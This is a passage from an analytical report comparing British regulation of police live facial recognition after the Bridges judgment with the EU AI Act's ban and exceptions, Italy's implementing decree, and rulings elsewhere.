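The Home Office had planned to publish its response within 12 weeks, but did so on 4 November 2026, almost nine months after the consultation closed. In the meantime, the High Court had upheld the Metropolitan Police's LFR policy. The force therefore no longer needed a new statute to keep using LFR in London, but ministers decided to legislate anyway.

The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promised specific powers and duties for the organisations allowed to use these technologies. The law would apply to other public bodies as well as law enforcement. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of existing oversight roles, monitor compliance and enforce standards.

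The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that, in extreme cases, the new body could take enforcement action that might lead a court to ban a force from using the technology. This would be a considerable change from Bridges, in which a private citizen had to bring the case with a campaign group's support. He obtained a declaration, but no injunction, more than two and a half years after the first Cardiff deployment. Under the new system, a regulator could act without waiting for someone to sue, though a judge would still decide whether to grant an injunction.

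The government would consult the new body when writing a statutory code of practice for police. A national code could reduce the variation that the Court of Appeal allowed when it accepted local policies as law. Webster had seen practice differ between forces at recent LFR deployments, so the 2022 guidance had not ended that variation.

The proposals would also require rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. This goes further than the equality ruling in Bridges, which did not specify a test. Independent testing would make it harder for a force to rely on a supplier's assurances. But the Home Office did not say how large a difference in error rates would be acceptable, or whether testers would have to use the same thresholds and watchlist sizes as officers on the street.

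A separate statutory code would cover businesses, including shops that use facial recognition to deal with crime. Bridges had little influence on this part of the plan, because the human rights and equality duties central to the case apply to public authorities and generally not to private companies.

### The rule on where police may use LFR

The proposal closest to the text of the judgment is about where police can use facial recognition. The government said the law would make clear that its use must be "intelligence led and proportionate", so that police use it only when they believe wanted people could be in an area.

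The Court of Appeal had discussed almost the same idea at paragraphs 96 and 130 of its judgment, but the government's wording is weaker. It covers places where wanted people "could" be present, which might be almost any busy street, whereas the judges had in mind places where police had reason to expect people on the watchlist. The announcement also refers to what officers believe without saying that they need reasonable grounds. In Bridges, the court found the South Wales rules unlawful because they left too much to individual officers, so a test based only on an officer's belief would risk repeating the fault. The requirement for intelligence may make the test objective, but that depends on how the legislation defines that requirement.

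The new law's wording would matter most for crime hotspots, where some of the people on the Metropolitan Police's watchlists don't need any connection to the area. The force could probably continue as before if the law requires only that some wanted people could be present, but it would have to shorten its watchlists considerably if police must have reasonable grounds to expect each person on the list to be there.

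### The details still missing

On 17 November, Webster welcomed the government's plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, 2026) but listed seven gaps. He asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code, how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and who would decide whether a particular use of the technology was effective and acceptable. He also asked what oversight would involve in practice, how national standards would develop, how the rules would be enforced on businesses, and whether the new body would have enough resources.

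Because of the objection that the police write the limits on their own power, it matters which rules go in the Act and which go in the code. If the rules on watchlists and locations are in the code, ministers will write them instead of the police, and could usually revise them more easily than an Act. The consultation had suggested that Parliament might approve a code containing the rules on bias, but MPs have less influence when they approve a finished text than when they debate and amend a bill.

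The government intends to include the framework in its Police Reform Bill. Webster was still waiting for the bill when he made his statement, and ministers had not introduced it by early December 2026, so its text could not yet be checked against their promises. On 25 November, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced an investigation of technology in policing, including LFR, which may give MPs evidence for debating the bill. Police forces continue to use LFR under their own policies, and the government has invested £11 million to triple the number of vans available to them.

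## How does the British approach compare with the EU AI Act and the law elsewhere?

In Britain, police may use LFR if they publish clear enough rules and use it proportionately. The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024, bans police from using LFR in public except for three purposes, and even then national law must permit it and a judge or independent authority must approve. A deployment could therefore satisfy the Bridges ruling but break EU law if police were looking for people suspected of offences that the Act's exceptions don't cover.

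### The ban and its three exceptions

The Act regulates "remote biometric identification", which *Recital 17* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes as the automated recognition of physical or behavioural features by comparing them with stored data. The term covers identification by gait or voice as well as LFR. Matthew Ryder recommended a similarly broad scope for a British statute.

In June 2023 the European Parliament supported a complete ban on real-time use. The compromise that followed in December departed from that position, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*. Article 5(1)(h), which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, bans real-time identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary to:

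- search for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable;
- locate or identify someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II of the Act, if the maximum sentence for it in that country is at least four years.

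The 16 entries in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex II* include terrorism, murder, grievous bodily injury, rape, kidnapping, the sexual exploitation of children, and organised or armed robbery. The annex also lists trafficking in people, drugs, weapons, human organs or nuclear material, as well as hijacking, sabotage, environmental crime and crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court. The last entry is membership of a criminal organisation involved in any of the other offences. Ordinary theft, burglary, fraud and criminal damage are not on the list.

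The four-year threshold is less strict than it looks because it refers to the longest sentence the law allows, not the sentence a particular suspect is likely to receive. A small-scale drug dealer could qualify in a country with heavy maximum penalties for trafficking.

### Who has to approve each use

Each member state decides whether to let police use LFR under the exceptions, and can limit that use to some of the three purposes or some of the listed offences. If it passes no law allowing the use, the ban applies in full.

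Where national law allows LFR, the police must assess its effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. They need prior authorisation from a judicial authority, or from an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The European Commission's *Recital 35* requires express authorisation for each use, so a court cannot approve a force's whole LFR programme at once.

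The authority must have objective evidence or clear indications that the use is necessary and proportionate. It must also limit the duration, the area and the people sought to what is strictly necessary. In an urgent case the police may start first, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results.

The AI Act's limits on people and area resemble the "who" and "where" questions in Bridges. However, a British force writes its own policy and one of its own officers authorises each deployment, whereas the Act requires a decision from outside the police.

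Police must also notify two regulators of each use, and the Commission must publish annual figures. As in Britain, nobody may rely on the software's output alone to make a decision that has adverse legal consequences for a person.

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the Commission published guidelines on it two days later. The guidelines are not binding, but regulators use them, and Germany's Federal Network Agency based its own overview of the Act's bans, *Prohibited practices*, on them. A year after the bans began, no authority had announced any action under them, and responsibility was scattered among many national bodies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The EU rule is stricter than the British one on paper, but it has had little testing.

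### Searching stored images

The Act treats retrospective facial recognition more leniently. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, police searching for a particular suspect or convicted person must ask a judge or an administrative authority for permission beforehand or within 48 hours. They may not run searches that have no link to a crime, a criminal threat, criminal proceedings or a specific missing person.

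A large exception allows police to make the first identification of a potential suspect without authorisation if they base it on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This appears to cover the most familiar use of the technology, in which detectives compare a CCTV still of an unknown person with a database of custody images. For such searches, the Act would require little more independent approval than British law does.

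Article 26 is not yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the timetable that July. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date for the systems listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. The delay does not affect the ban on real-time use.

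Other laws still apply in the meantime. In Austria, police compared a photograph taken at a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and began a criminal investigation of an innocent person. *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, by the digital rights group epicenter.works, reports that the authority found the search unlawful after the group complained.

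The postponement also affects protection against bias, because it delays the Act's requirements on the data quality and accuracy of high-risk systems. British police already have to make reasonable enquiries about bias under the public sector equality duty.

### Would the Cardiff deployment pass?

On 21 December 2017 South Wales Police put cameras in a Cardiff shopping street to look for one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 suspects. Applying all three sets of rules to these watchlists shows where they differ, although the AI Act did not exist at the time and does not bind British police now.

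| Rules | Would the deployment pass? | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges | No, though the same watchlists might pass under better rules | Whether published rules limit who is on the watchlist and where the cameras go |
| Metropolitan Police policy, 2024 | Not with the full list of suspects | Whether the street is a crime hotspot, and whether the suspects' offences are linked to it |
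| EU AI Act | No, except perhaps for the one serious suspect | Whether each person is sought for a listed offence |

The Court of Appeal found this deployment unlawful because of flaws in South Wales Police's documents, which the force could have fixed without removing anyone from its watchlist. The judges considered suspects and people wanted on warrants to be objective categories, so the force mainly needed to publish those categories, add real criteria for choosing locations, and carry out a proper impact assessment and a proper investigation into bias.

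Under the London policy, the force would probably have relied on the rules for hotspots. It would have had to show that Queen Street was in the top quarter of the local area for crime or rising crime, and a large number of shoppers would not have been enough. It could then have kept the person suspected of a serious crime on the watchlist, along with the people wanted on warrants, since the policy allows anyone wanted by the courts. But it would have had to cut the list of 536 suspects, which in effect covered every crime suspect in the force's area. The policy allows suspects in less serious crimes only if they are local and their type of offence is linked to the hotspot.

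The AI Act would have removed far more names from the watchlist. Even if national law permitted everything the Act allows, the police could have relied only on the exception for listed offences, because they were not looking for missing people or responding to an imminent threat. A list of all suspects in an area presumably contains many accused of theft, burglary or minor assault, none of whom would qualify. Someone wanted on a warrant would qualify only if the underlying offence did, so a shoplifter who had missed a court date would not.

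That might leave only the one serious suspect, if the offence was on the list. The force would then have had to persuade a judge that scanning a busy street for eight hours was strictly necessary to find that person, which would have been hard without evidence that the suspect was likely to be there.

### How Italy used the exceptions

Italy shows how much depends on national law. Early in 2026 its Parliament extended a moratorium on facial recognition in public places until 31 December 2027, which the digital rights network Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026) welcomed. In June, however, the government sent Parliament a draft decree on police use of AI that included rules for real-time identification.

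Italy's draft legislative decree, the Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), required trained staff to review the software's results before police took action based on them that affected people's legal position. It also required training on bias and error, particularly in biometric recognition. According to the draft, however, its police provisions created no obligations beyond those in the AI Act.

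Critics objected to both the real-time and the retrospective rules. *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a submission to Parliament, asked for drug trafficking to be removed from the offences that could justify real-time use. It also opposed an article on retrospective recognition of people entering places or events that raise public order concerns. The lawyer Francesco Paolo Micozzi (2026), in *Relazione per l’audizione*, told Parliament that the draft did not fully follow the law under which ministers wrote it.

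Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026) reports that on 30 July a Commission spokesperson said facial recognition in public spaces was subject to "a clear ban", and a parliamentary committee postponed its vote. The spokesperson overstated the ban, because the Act allows national exceptions. The next day, Magenta (2026) set out the three permitted purposes in *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale*.

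The cabinet approved a revised decree on 4 August. It kept the basic scheme but provided for checks by both prosecutors and judges, ruled out a permanent biometric archive and strengthened the data protection authority's role, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026).

Italy also changed its rules on stored images. Police may keep footage from squares, stadiums and marches for seven days, but may run facial recognition on it only after a crime. Vinciguerra (2026), in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*, adds that police may use facial recognition only to confirm the identity of someone they already suspect, not to search a large archive for a suspect. On this point Italy is stricter than the AI Act, which exempts the first identification of a suspect from authorisation.

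Reports disagreed about who would authorise real-time use. The deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, said prosecutors and judges would divide the task, partly according to urgency. But Zazoom's *Riconoscimento facciale in tempo reale salta l’autorizzazione del magistrato* (2026) reported that police would apply to the prosecutor, contrary to a parliamentary committee's proposal.

The AI Act requires approval from a judicial or independent authority. Italian prosecutors are magistrates, which supports treating them as judicial. But in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, in an Estonian case about phone records, that a prosecutor who directs the investigation is not independent enough to authorise police access to the records. If the same reasoning applies to facial recognition, a prosecutor's approval may not satisfy the Act.

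There was also a dispute about what happens to data that police collect without permission. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* reported that the decree requires police to delete it but includes an exception of uncertain scope, and that the approved text was still awaiting official publication. The AI Act has no such exception where an authority refuses an urgent request. On 1 October, McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (2026) reported an Italian deployment and said the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency was monitoring concerns about privacy and surveillance across Europe.

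### Should Britain copy the EU?

The EU AI Act contains much of what Edward Bridges's lawyers failed to obtain in court, because it limits the offences for which police can use live facial recognition and requires evidence for each use. Similar rules in Britain would also address the objection that police set the limits on their own power, because Parliament would have to choose the permitted purposes and someone outside the force would have to approve each deployment.

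When the Home Office announced its planned statute in November 2026, it did not mention prior approval by a judge, who could prevent a scan by refusing permission. Its proposed watchdog could take action against a force that broke the rules, but a watchdog usually acts after it discovers a problem.

Some campaigners think the EU model is itself too weak. The Italian rights group Antigone objected that the decree would implement police exemptions that digital rights organisations had opposed at EU level. Amnesty International has campaigned since January 2021 for a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance. The argument for a ban is that cameras looking for one kidnapper still have to process the face of everyone who walks past, and once a city has installed them, a later government can extend their use to other offences.

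Supporters of the British approach can argue that the EU rule would stop police finding people the public wants them to find. The Home Office reported that officers at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders, and arrested seven for breaching court orders or failing to keep police informed of their details. Police in the EU could not use real-time recognition to check whether offenders are obeying such conditions, because this is not one of the three purposes the AI Act allows.

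The same figures also show why some people want tighter limits. Police stopped 79 people without arresting them for a breach, and those people were apparently entitled to be there. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how intrusive the stops were and how serious the seven breaches were. The announcement doesn't include either detail.

Permanent cameras would be even harder to fit into the EU model, which limits searches to what is strictly necessary in time, area and the people sought. An authority could approve a weekend search for a named murder suspect around a station, but it could hardly approve scanning Oxford Street every day for thousands of people.

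Parliament could adopt only part of the EU model, requiring independent approval but allowing police to look for a wider range of suspects than Annex II does. Police could still run operations such as those at crime hotspots, but they would have to justify the location and the watchlist to someone with no stake in the result. Of the EU system's two main features, independent approval better addresses the problem in Bridges, which was excessive police discretion. The other feature, the list of offences, sets out which crimes justify scanning a crowd.

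### Did Bridges influence the law abroad?

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, eight months after the Bridges ruling, so its officials could have drawn on the judgment, but little in the Act suggests that it depended on Bridges. The Act's main features are a ban, a list of offences and prior independent authorisation, none of which the Court of Appeal required. Its limits on people and places are closer to the ruling, but they also follow from the principles of necessity and proportionality that British and EU law share.

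In July 2023, the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously in *Glukhin v Russia* that Russia had violated Nikolay Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. Moscow police had identified him from images of him on the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester, and appear to have used live facial recognition to find and arrest him. A Russian court fined him for failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration. The European Court strongly doubted that Russian law was precise enough, but decided the privacy claim on the ground that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester was not necessary in a democratic society.

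*Glukhin* may set a stricter standard than *Bridges*. The Strasbourg court said live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification, while the Court of Appeal had placed it between a police database of protesters and the retention of DNA. The facts were very different, since Russia prosecuted Glukhin and nobody stopped Bridges. But British courts must take Strasbourg rulings into account, so *Glukhin* may matter more to future British cases than *Bridges* does to European ones, especially if police use live facial recognition at protests.

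Outside Europe, several bodies went further than the ruling. In New Zealand, a 2021 review by Nessa Lynch and Andrew Chen recommended that police continue to hold off using live facial recognition, and the police agreed. Canada's privacy commissioners issued guidance for police in 2022 and called for a law specific to facial recognition. That year, researchers at the University of Technology Sydney proposed a model law for Australia with stricter duties for riskier uses.

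All three came after Bridges and share its concern with clear limits, but that does not show that the ruling caused them. The Court of Appeal did not order a pause, a dedicated statute or duties graded by risk. Bridges is more useful to foreign lawmakers as an example of how vague police rules can fail than as a guide to what should replace them.
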